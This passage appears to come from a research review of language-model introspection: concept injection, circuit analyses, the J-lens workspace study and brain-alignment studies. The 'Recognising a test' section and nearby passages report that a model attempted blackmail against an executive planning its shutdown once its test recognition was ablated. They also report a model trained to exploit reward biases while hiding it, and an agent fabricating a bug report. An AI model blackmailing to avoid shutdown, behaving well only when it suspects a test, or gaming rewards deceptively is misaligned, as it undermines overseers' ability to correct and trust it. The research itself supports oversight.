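The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and they could not see their own choices while reporting. But training may have stored a fact about each preference as well as the preference, so the models could report it without observing any decision as they made it. The known-entity features allow a similar reading, because they seem to work separately from the circuits that retrieve the facts. To test whether a model is reporting its current state, researchers would need to change that state and see whether the report changes too.

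### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's concept injection does this in five steps:

1. Make a vector. To get one for "bread", the experimenter gives the model "Tell me about bread", records the activation just before its reply, and subtracts the average activation for other words.
2. Choose a layer and a strength, and steer the model with the vector at that layer.
3. Ask the question. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues through the reply.
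4. Run control trials with the same prompt and no injection.
5. Score the replies. A success must be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept.

The order in the last step matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words at the best setting. For Opus 4.1, that setting was a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the commercial Claude models reported detecting a thought in 100 control trials. Abstract nouns such as "justice" worked best. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

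Most trials failed. The model usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In one case, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

A model might claim to detect an injected concept only because the injection makes it more likely to mention that concept, and the claim is one way to do so. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded 18% of the time. The ability did depend on the model knowing what to look for, since only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection when the prompt just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual.

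### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey also tested whether models consult their own earlier activations when nobody asks them to introspect. The model read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind, but the experimenter prefilled its reply, meaning he wrote part of it for the model, with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

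Lindsey then injected "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with what its earlier activations were preparing it to say. If it had only judged from the text whether "bread" fitted, the injection should have made no difference.

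Injection worked best for this test at a layer just over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their activations, by telling them to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activations moved further towards that word's vector than when the models were told not to think about it. However, the prompt names the word, so a model can do this without knowing anything about its own activations.

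Aoki and colleagues removed that clue. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each. The score came from a probe on the models' activations, such as one that detects positive sentiment, but the models were told only to maximise it. In some sessions higher readings earned higher scores, in others lower readings did, and in the rest the scores were random. In the sentiment test, readings from the middle layer rose in all three conditions, so the feedback did not cause the rise. Across four open models and three kinds of content, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. The feedback was noisy, because the probes were only 73% accurate on average. Even so, the results give little reason to think that these models can control a state they have to discover for themselves.

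### How Gemma detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind reports of injected thoughts. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model detected about 39% of the injections and made no false claims on control trials. Detection rates for individual concepts ranged from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments".

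Using transcoders, the researchers found "gate" features in the later layers that push the model towards answering "no". The gates are active by default, and an injection suppresses them through other features, which the researchers call evidence carriers. Each carrier becomes more active as the activations move further in its preferred direction, and this reduces the gates' activity. Some carriers relate to the injected concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others normally respond to interjections and changes of subject.

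As a simplified example, suppose a model has one gate, with a default activation of 10, and everything else puts the score for "yes" 4 above the score for "no". The gate reduces this difference by 10, to 4 − 10 = −6, so the model answers "no". Injecting "granite" activates four carriers, each of which lowers the gate by 2. The gate falls to 2, the difference becomes 4 − 2 = 2, and the model answers "yes". Injecting "constellations" could activate four different carriers and have the same effect on the gate.

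In tests on the real circuit, Macar and colleagues injected a concept but held the gates at their normal levels, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to the levels seen during injection without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activation of the most important gate. No small group of the hundreds of thousands of carriers was essential.

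Naming the concept mostly depends on mechanisms other than the gates. The researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought and let it finish the sentence. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and still did so 46.2% of the time when they held the gates at their normal levels. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as the injections moved towards the end of the network. This makes sense if the injected vector makes words for the concept more likely once the model has started to name something.

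### The role of preference training

The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The important stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers then repeated this stage on a small scale with variations:

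| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate example responses | −11.5 |
| The same, then the developers' DPO | +9.8 |
| The same, then a short run of DPO | +14.4 |
| Short run with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| Short run with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Short run that only imitates the preferred responses | −13.5 |

The model's ability to introspect evidently depends on the comparison between preferred and rejected responses. The subject of the responses matters much less, since removing any one subject from the training data left the ability intact. The model therefore does not learn to introspect from examples about introspection, and Macar and colleagues could not explain how preference training produces the ability.

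Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when always added to the activations, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false positives. The vector seems to make the model more likely to report what its circuits already detect, since the same layers remained the best places to inject a concept.

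### Detected inside, denied in the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a model that detects injections internally but denies them. They injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only from the keys and values its attention heads had stored during that exchange.

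The logit lens showed that an injection made "yes" more likely from about layer 48 of 64 onward. The effect peaked around layers 58 to 62, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. By default, an injection raised the final probability of "yes" from 0.2% to just 0.3%, so anyone who only sampled the model's answers would conclude that it detected nothing.

The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The document's content does not fully explain this increase, since the most accurate of the 24 prompts, at 84%, described the injection vaguely and included a page of meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%. Prompts that wrongly described the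 injection as a change to the model's parameters worked about as well as correct ones, so the model does not seem to identify what kind of change it has detected.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, its late layers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. Those layers identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

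### A push towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might make a model less confident in answering "no" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting concepts while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online article that repeats the experiment on 14 open models, argues that counting answers can miss the effect.

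An injection can raise the score for "yes" relative to "no" by the same amount on two questions but change only one answer. Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is −4 for the question about injected thoughts and −12 for "Is the Earth flat?". If an injection adds 5 to both differences, the probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 73% for the first question but stays below 0.1% for the second.

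The article therefore compares the scores themselves. Averaged over the 14 models, injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts towards "yes" almost exactly as much as it shifted answers to factual questions. Individual models differed widely, and the shift on the injection question was much larger than on factual questions in some and much smaller in others. The article attributes the shifts to injection pulling every answer towards even odds. Consistent with this, answers to obvious "yes" questions, such as whether the Earth is round, moved towards "no" in several models, but in others they moved further towards "yes".

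A pull towards even odds can't explain all the detections. It could raise the chance of a "yes" to 50% at most, but Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time. Macar and colleagues also tested the difference between pairs of concept vectors in both directions. For concepts that Gemma usually detected, 23.3% of pairs triggered detection both ways. If detection depended only on how far a vector points towards "yes", reversing the vector should have prevented it. Godet, who had raised the same objection in 2025, later found that a model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

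In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B with questions that closely resembled the original question about detecting an injected thought. When they injected a concept and asked whether another model had received one, the models said "yes" at many layers as often as they did about themselves. Detection claims from those layers are therefore poor evidence of introspection. At one of the best settings for Qwen, 29% of trials led it to claim that it felt it had hands, and 16% led it to claim that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims.

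Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that longer prompts about the model itself also lowered detection in the early layers. The bias towards "yes" therefore fully explains the detection rate in some layers and some models and inflates it in others, but at the best settings there is still an effect that the bias does not explain.

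### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald found that, across 821 concepts, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Its wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, and 75% of them were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, common and pleasant words.

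Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept's name. This raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.
- They stopped the injection before the model replied. Detection hardly changed, but in the later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
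- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

These results suggest that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, while the continuing injection gradually makes the right word more likely. *Introspection or entropy?* also supports this with a test that names a concept in the question. The models were no more likely to say "yes" to a question about "oceans" when the injected concept was "oceans" than when it was a distant concept, such as "masquerades".

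This explains why correct naming is weak evidence of introspection, and it fits the separate paths that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma. It casts doubt on half of Lindsey's criterion for success, since naming the concept may show only that steering works. It doesn't cast doubt on detection, which Lederman and Mahowald regard as a real form of introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of how people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

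Two other results depend on which concept was injected, not just on whether the model detected something unusual. In the prefill test, an injection made the model accept the prefilled word as its own only if it matched that word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could recover most of the nine concepts after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the stored activations may keep making the concept's name more likely without the model recognising that anyone injected it. That is plausible when the model picks a word from a list, and it could also apply to the prefill test if the earlier injection makes "bread" seem like the expected word.

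### Prompts mistaken for injections

Lindsey's experiment has only two kinds of trial, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third kind, which they call gaslighting, where the prompt tells the model at length that it is obsessed with a concept and must mention it constantly, but nobody edits its activations.

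When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often labelled these prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B did so 48.5% of the time, although it reported only 10.9% of real injections. The researchers then offered prompt manipulation as a third answer. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one wording of the question:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
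|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected thought | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After an injection, the model usually detected that something had happened but could not identify the kind of interference. With different wording, it tended to call both kinds injections.

This is good evidence that these models detect irregularities in general. It applies less clearly to the circuit in Gemma, because Singh and colleagues got their best results by injecting concepts between layers 2 and 8, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through the model and Macar and colleagues injected at layer 37. When a concept is injected as early as in Singh's experiments, nearly the whole network processes it, much as it would a word in the prompt, so the two may be unusually hard to tell apart.

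Failing to identify the source doesn't rule out introspection. A person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing whether an advertisement or a memory caused it, and Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine internal monitor might have the same limitation. They also accept that concept injection meets the privileged-access requirement, since the conversation text contains no sign of the injection.

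### Representing a state as one's own

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order representation, meaning an internal state that is about another internal state. Even a perfect score on the three-way test would not meet this requirement. Every layer of a transformer reads the activations of earlier layers, so a model that classifies a film review as positive does so by reading its own activations. This would not count as introspection, because the model represents something about the review, not about its own processing.

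They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. The reports could be very reliable, but the rule would only be detecting length. They suggest three kinds of evidence that a feature represents something like "my processing is abnormal":

- It responds to many relevant kinds of abnormality.
- Other parts of the model use it as information about the model's processing, for example to express more caution.
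- It follows the abnormality itself when researchers separate this from cues such as vector length.

Lindsey's fourth requirement is similar, and he acknowledges that concept injection provides only indirect evidence for it. The circuit in Gemma meets part of the standard, because its gates respond to disturbances in many directions. But many of the gate features are also active in ordinary text just before or during a negative answer. They may therefore represent "the answer is no" rather than "my activations are normal". If so, an injection changes the model's report without the model representing its own state as disturbed.

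## The concepts a model is ready to put into words

Lindsey's concept injection tests whether a model can report a state that researchers have put into it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for states that arise without injection and that the model is disposed to put into words. They found that these states support reports and also carry unspoken steps of reasoning, judgements about the situation and, after post-training, the Assistant's reactions. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

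### How the J-lens works

Suppose researchers change the activation vector at layer ℓ and position *t* by a tiny amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at *t* and at later positions. For a small enough change, the effect at position *t*′ is

change in *h*(final, *t*′) ≈ [∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)] δ.

The part in square brackets is a matrix called a Jacobian. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which entry *i* of the final vector changes with entry *j* of the earlier one. The matrix differs from text to text, because the model uses the same concept for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 texts:

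*J*ℓ = the average, over texts, positions *t* and positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*)),

where norm is a rescaling step and *W* is the matrix that gives every token a score. The result is a ranking of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

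In an invented example, a small push in one direction raises the score for "France" by 1 in each of four texts. It also raises the score for "Paris" by 2 in one of them, about capitals, and for "wine" by 2 in another, about drinks. The average increase across the four texts is 1 for "France" and 0.5 each for "Paris" and "wine", so "France" is the lens's top word for the direction.

The logit lens is the same calculation with *J*ℓ left out. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. For a question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments before "Mars" and "red", and the tuned lens showed "red" throughout.

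Each token has its own J-lens vector, a row of *WJ*ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these vectors one could build almost any activation. To get a more selective set, the researchers limited how many they could combine. The J-space consists of all vectors of the form

*c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ,

where the *v*s are J-lens vectors, no *c* is negative, and *k* is usually at most 25. That is roughly how many J-lens vectors stand out from the noise at once. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest vector of this form, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

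### Swapping what the model is about to say

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

This is what one would expect of directions chosen for their effect on words. The researchers therefore checked whether the rest of the activation could do the same job. They made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each for swaps:

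| Vectors used for the swap | Swaps that put the new item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. A model can evidently hold a lot of information about a concept in a form that hardly affects whether it names the concept. But the comparison favours the J-space part, because the method selects that part for its influence on words, so tasks in which the model never says the concept are a fairer test.

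### Unspoken steps

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

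Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same layers. Neel Nanda, who had earlier found the linear board code in Othello-GPT, found this evidence persuasive in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of replies that Anthropic invited. Nanda also replicated the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation may still be right in some cases.

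When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so later layers must have calculated with it. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

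The model can also use one J-lens vector to answer different questions. After the vector for "France" was replaced with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for France's. Such swaps worked much better for countries than for the other categories tested, which were months, animals and number words. At normal strength, they gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 cases for countries, none of 48 for number words and 76 of 192 overall.

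The researchers also asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, it showed "nine" and then "seven". The model can therefore calculate one thing while writing another. Its control over what enters the J-space is less clear. Mentioning a concept in the prompt had almost as much effect as asking the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept barely reduced this effect, and calling the concept irrelevant reduced it more.

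### What works without the J-space

Information can shape a model's output without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

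The count of characters in a line behaves similarly. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping number words didn't move the breaks. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters is a clear example of a representation a model can use without being ready to put it into words.

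To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

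Anthropic's summary of the study lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. This is true for multiple-choice questions, but open trivia questions were among the tasks where performance fell sharply. The division between "automatic" and "flexible" tasks therefore rests partly on the experiment's results, and the researchers cannot yet predict which side a new task will fall on.

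### From noise to concepts to output

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they show concepts that often persist over several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead. For example, while the model was copying "crookedly", the reading changed from "orange" to "edly", the end of the word.

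The early noise could mean that the first layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the J-lens fails to read what they contain. An experiment that didn't use the lens also found a change at this depth. The researchers ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. This shows that something changes at that depth, but it doesn't prove that the earlier layers contain no concepts the model could put into words.

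### Recognising a test

The J-space also contains judgements that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability and received invented reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply. While the model was reading them, the J-lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", as in "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions or false information in material a model will read.

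In the blackmail scenario, where Claude can threaten an executive who is about to shut it down, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readout early in the prompt. The researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 such words and fragments from Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The model had evidently behaved well partly because it recognised the test, but it still refused in most runs after the edit and argued that blackmail is wrong. The edit also removed the directions for words such as "experiment" and "artificial", so it may have disrupted more than the recognition of a test.

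Measuring this recognition across many conversations is harder. The researchers built a score for Opus 4.6 from the readings for "fictional" and "simulation", relative to 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the score on all 11 sets of tests. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude, so the score isn't a reliable sign that the model has recognised a test in any particular conversation.

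Training can leave traces in the J-space too. One experimental model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that rate its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" These words never appeared in a comparison model. Another model had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised any, and words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared when it was given ordinary coding requests. Such words may reflect what a model has read about rather than what it is about to do.

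### The Assistant's reactions

Base models already have a J-space, but post-training changes its contents. In one example, a user reports taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the post-trained model's J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's showed "pain", "now" and "feels". Both models then gave similar replies. The main difference was that the post-trained model had formed the Assistant's reaction while still reading the user's message. The same happened with "sorry" and "grief" when users mentioned a death in passing.

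The Assistant Axis places the Assistant among other characters. These results suggest that post-training also gives its point of view a special place, even in text that the Assistant isn't writing. Three more experiments looked for signs that the model tracks its own departures from that character:

- When Sonnet 4.5 played someone else, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of its turn.
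- When researchers wrote the start of its answer so that it chose an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared. The model nevertheless argued for that option 88% of the time.
- When told not to think about something, it failed, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model.

"Damn" looks like a reaction to the model's own failure, but the instruction not to think about something could produce the word whether or not the model fails. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated these two explanations. A reaction to the model's own failure would come close to the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues ask for.

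If the J-space links what a model would say to how it reasons, training the model to answer questions differently should also change its behavior when it isn't questioned. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task with questions such as what the most honest next step would be. They trained it only on answers based on Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. In later tests without interruptions, the model had to report on a software bug that an agent had fabricated earlier in the transcript. Its average dishonesty rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the trained model's J-space raised the rating to 0.22, but the same removal had no effect on the original model. On a second test of deception, a similar removal reversed only part of the improvement.

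### The comparison with a global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the processors. The workspace can hold only a little at a time. In the neural version of the theory that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing step called ignition.

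The J-space resembles such a workspace in what it does, and partly in how the network uses it. Feed-forward layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads specialise in copying these vectors between tokens. Switching off the 1% of heads that do this best cut the rate at which the model reported injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while switching off other heads did not lower it.

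Other parts of the analogy are weaker. The brain sustains its workspace through loops between regions, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass and can continue a line of thought only by writing text and reading it back. There is also no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. Their capacities are also hard to compare. People can hold about three or four items in mind. The J-space has about 25 active vectors, but many of these describe the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time, and one or two at any single layer.

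Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark, but they objected in their first draft that it had not shown ignition. The experiment with blended country names partly addresses that objection. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some representations in these models are available for both report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and where it goes. The J-lens selects vectors that influence later words, so the vectors might all be influential for unrelated reasons. Their doubt seems right, because the swaps show what individual concepts do, and nobody has yet explained how a concept gets into the J-space.

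Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect that a full account of how information becomes available will leave nothing about experience unexplained. Butlin and colleagues think availability and experience could occur separately, and remain highly uncertain about experience in language models. Removing J-space content made Claude describe its own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. But it did the same to Claude's descriptions of other people's experiences, so the result shows more about how Claude writes than about any experience it may have.

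### Longer words, cleaner readings and images

Because the J-lens reads single tokens, "blackmail" appears as "black". A variant, the template lens, averages activations from passages written to lead up to a chosen word, which can have any number of tokens. The researchers used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

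A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other, which is the information that binding tags carry. A more serious problem for safety monitoring is that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does. Nanda expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false alarms.

Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey designed the J++ lens, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, to reduce the noise. The original lens gives every position in its texts equal weight, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, computes an average Jacobian for each group, and combines these averages with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also borrows a better way of calculating the derivatives from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out words that appear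 for no good reason. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the unspoken steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the method to models that take both images and text. Their lens translates activations from the image-processing part of the model into the same vocabulary as those from the language part. An image can take up far more tokens than the question about it, so they gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight in the language part's average. The highest-ranked concepts in the readings depended on whether the question was about an object or its colour, and editing them could redirect answers that required several steps. In one model they followed through training, concepts became readable early, but the model learned only later to favour those relevant to the question.

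## Language models compared with vision models and the brain

Image networks develop layers that roughly match successive stages of the visual cortex, and researchers have looked for a similar match between language models and the brain areas that process language. Activations from language models predict brain activity, but there is much less evidence that the models' layers follow the order of brain areas. Researchers also disagree about how much of the prediction comes from simple properties of text.

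### Predicting brain activity from text

In these studies, people read or listen to a text while researchers record their brain activity, and a model processes the same text. The researchers fit a regression that predicts the recordings from one layer's activations, as they do with image networks. The brain score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on text not used to fit the regression. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies and found that 22 used this method.

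fMRI is slow compared with speech. One scan often takes about two seconds, and blood oxygen responds to a word only after a delay. Researchers therefore combine the activations for all the words in a scan and include activations from the previous several seconds in the regression. Electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, is much faster, but the participants are usually epilepsy patients who already have the electrodes for medical reasons.

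The most influential of three early studies that shaped the field was by Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), who compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main results. GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best, and in one dataset it explained all the variance not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which Schrimpf's team took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Untrained transformers also did surprisingly well, so the team suggested that the design itself might be brain-like.

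In 2022, Caucheteux and King also found that models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores. Their groups were far larger, with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG, according to Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*. In the same year, Goldstein and colleagues used ECoG and found that GPT-2's activations, which depend on context, predicted activity at more electrodes than static word vectors did, though static vectors still predicted activity at many.

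### Position, word rate and word meaning

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. In the main dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time, and the original study had randomly assigned individual sentences to training or testing. The regression could therefore train on sentences 1 and 3 of a passage and be tested on sentence 2. This is a problem because brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences have similar recordings whatever their content.

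To measure the problem, the researchers built a model that contains no language. It gives each passage its own code and neighbouring sentences in a passage similar codes. If a voxel's activity is 0.8 during sentence 1 and 0.6 during sentence 3, such a model might predict 0.7 for sentence 2. In the later and larger analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, on all three datasets. When the researchers held back whole passages instead, both models' scores fell, but only the language-free model's fell to zero.

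After the change, better next-word prediction also no longer reliably correlated with a higher brain score among models that use context, and GPT-2-style models no longer outperformed other designs.

The researchers next asked how much of the remaining match simple features could explain. They used the position of a word or sentence, the rate at which words appear and, for the passages, static word vectors. The share that these features account for is

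share = 1 − (*R*²(features + model) − *R*²(features)) / *R*²(model).

Suppose the features alone explain 4.0% of the variance, the language model alone explains 4.5%, and both together explain 4.8%. Adding the model to the features explains only 0.8 points more, so the features account for 1 − 0.8/4.5, or 82%, of the variance the model explains.

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT-2 XL's result |
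|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI, 10 people | Position, word rate, static word vectors | over 85% |
| Sentences, ECoG, 5 people | Position, word rate | over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI, 5 people | Position, word rate | nearly 100% |

For an untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the score in every dataset. Feghhi and colleagues explain that the network's feed-forward layers turn inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so when researchers add up the activations for all the words in a sentence, the total grows with the number of words. The network also adds a vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same place in different passages have similar activations. The untrained network's score is therefore poor evidence that the transformer architecture itself resembles the brain.

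These simple features don't all count against the models equally. We learn little about language from a match that comes from word rate. A match that comes from static word vectors is a real similarity, because it means that the brain and the model both distinguish words by meaning, though it doesn't require a large language model. Position is harder to interpret because, in the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as people build up its meaning, so position may partly stand in for that process.

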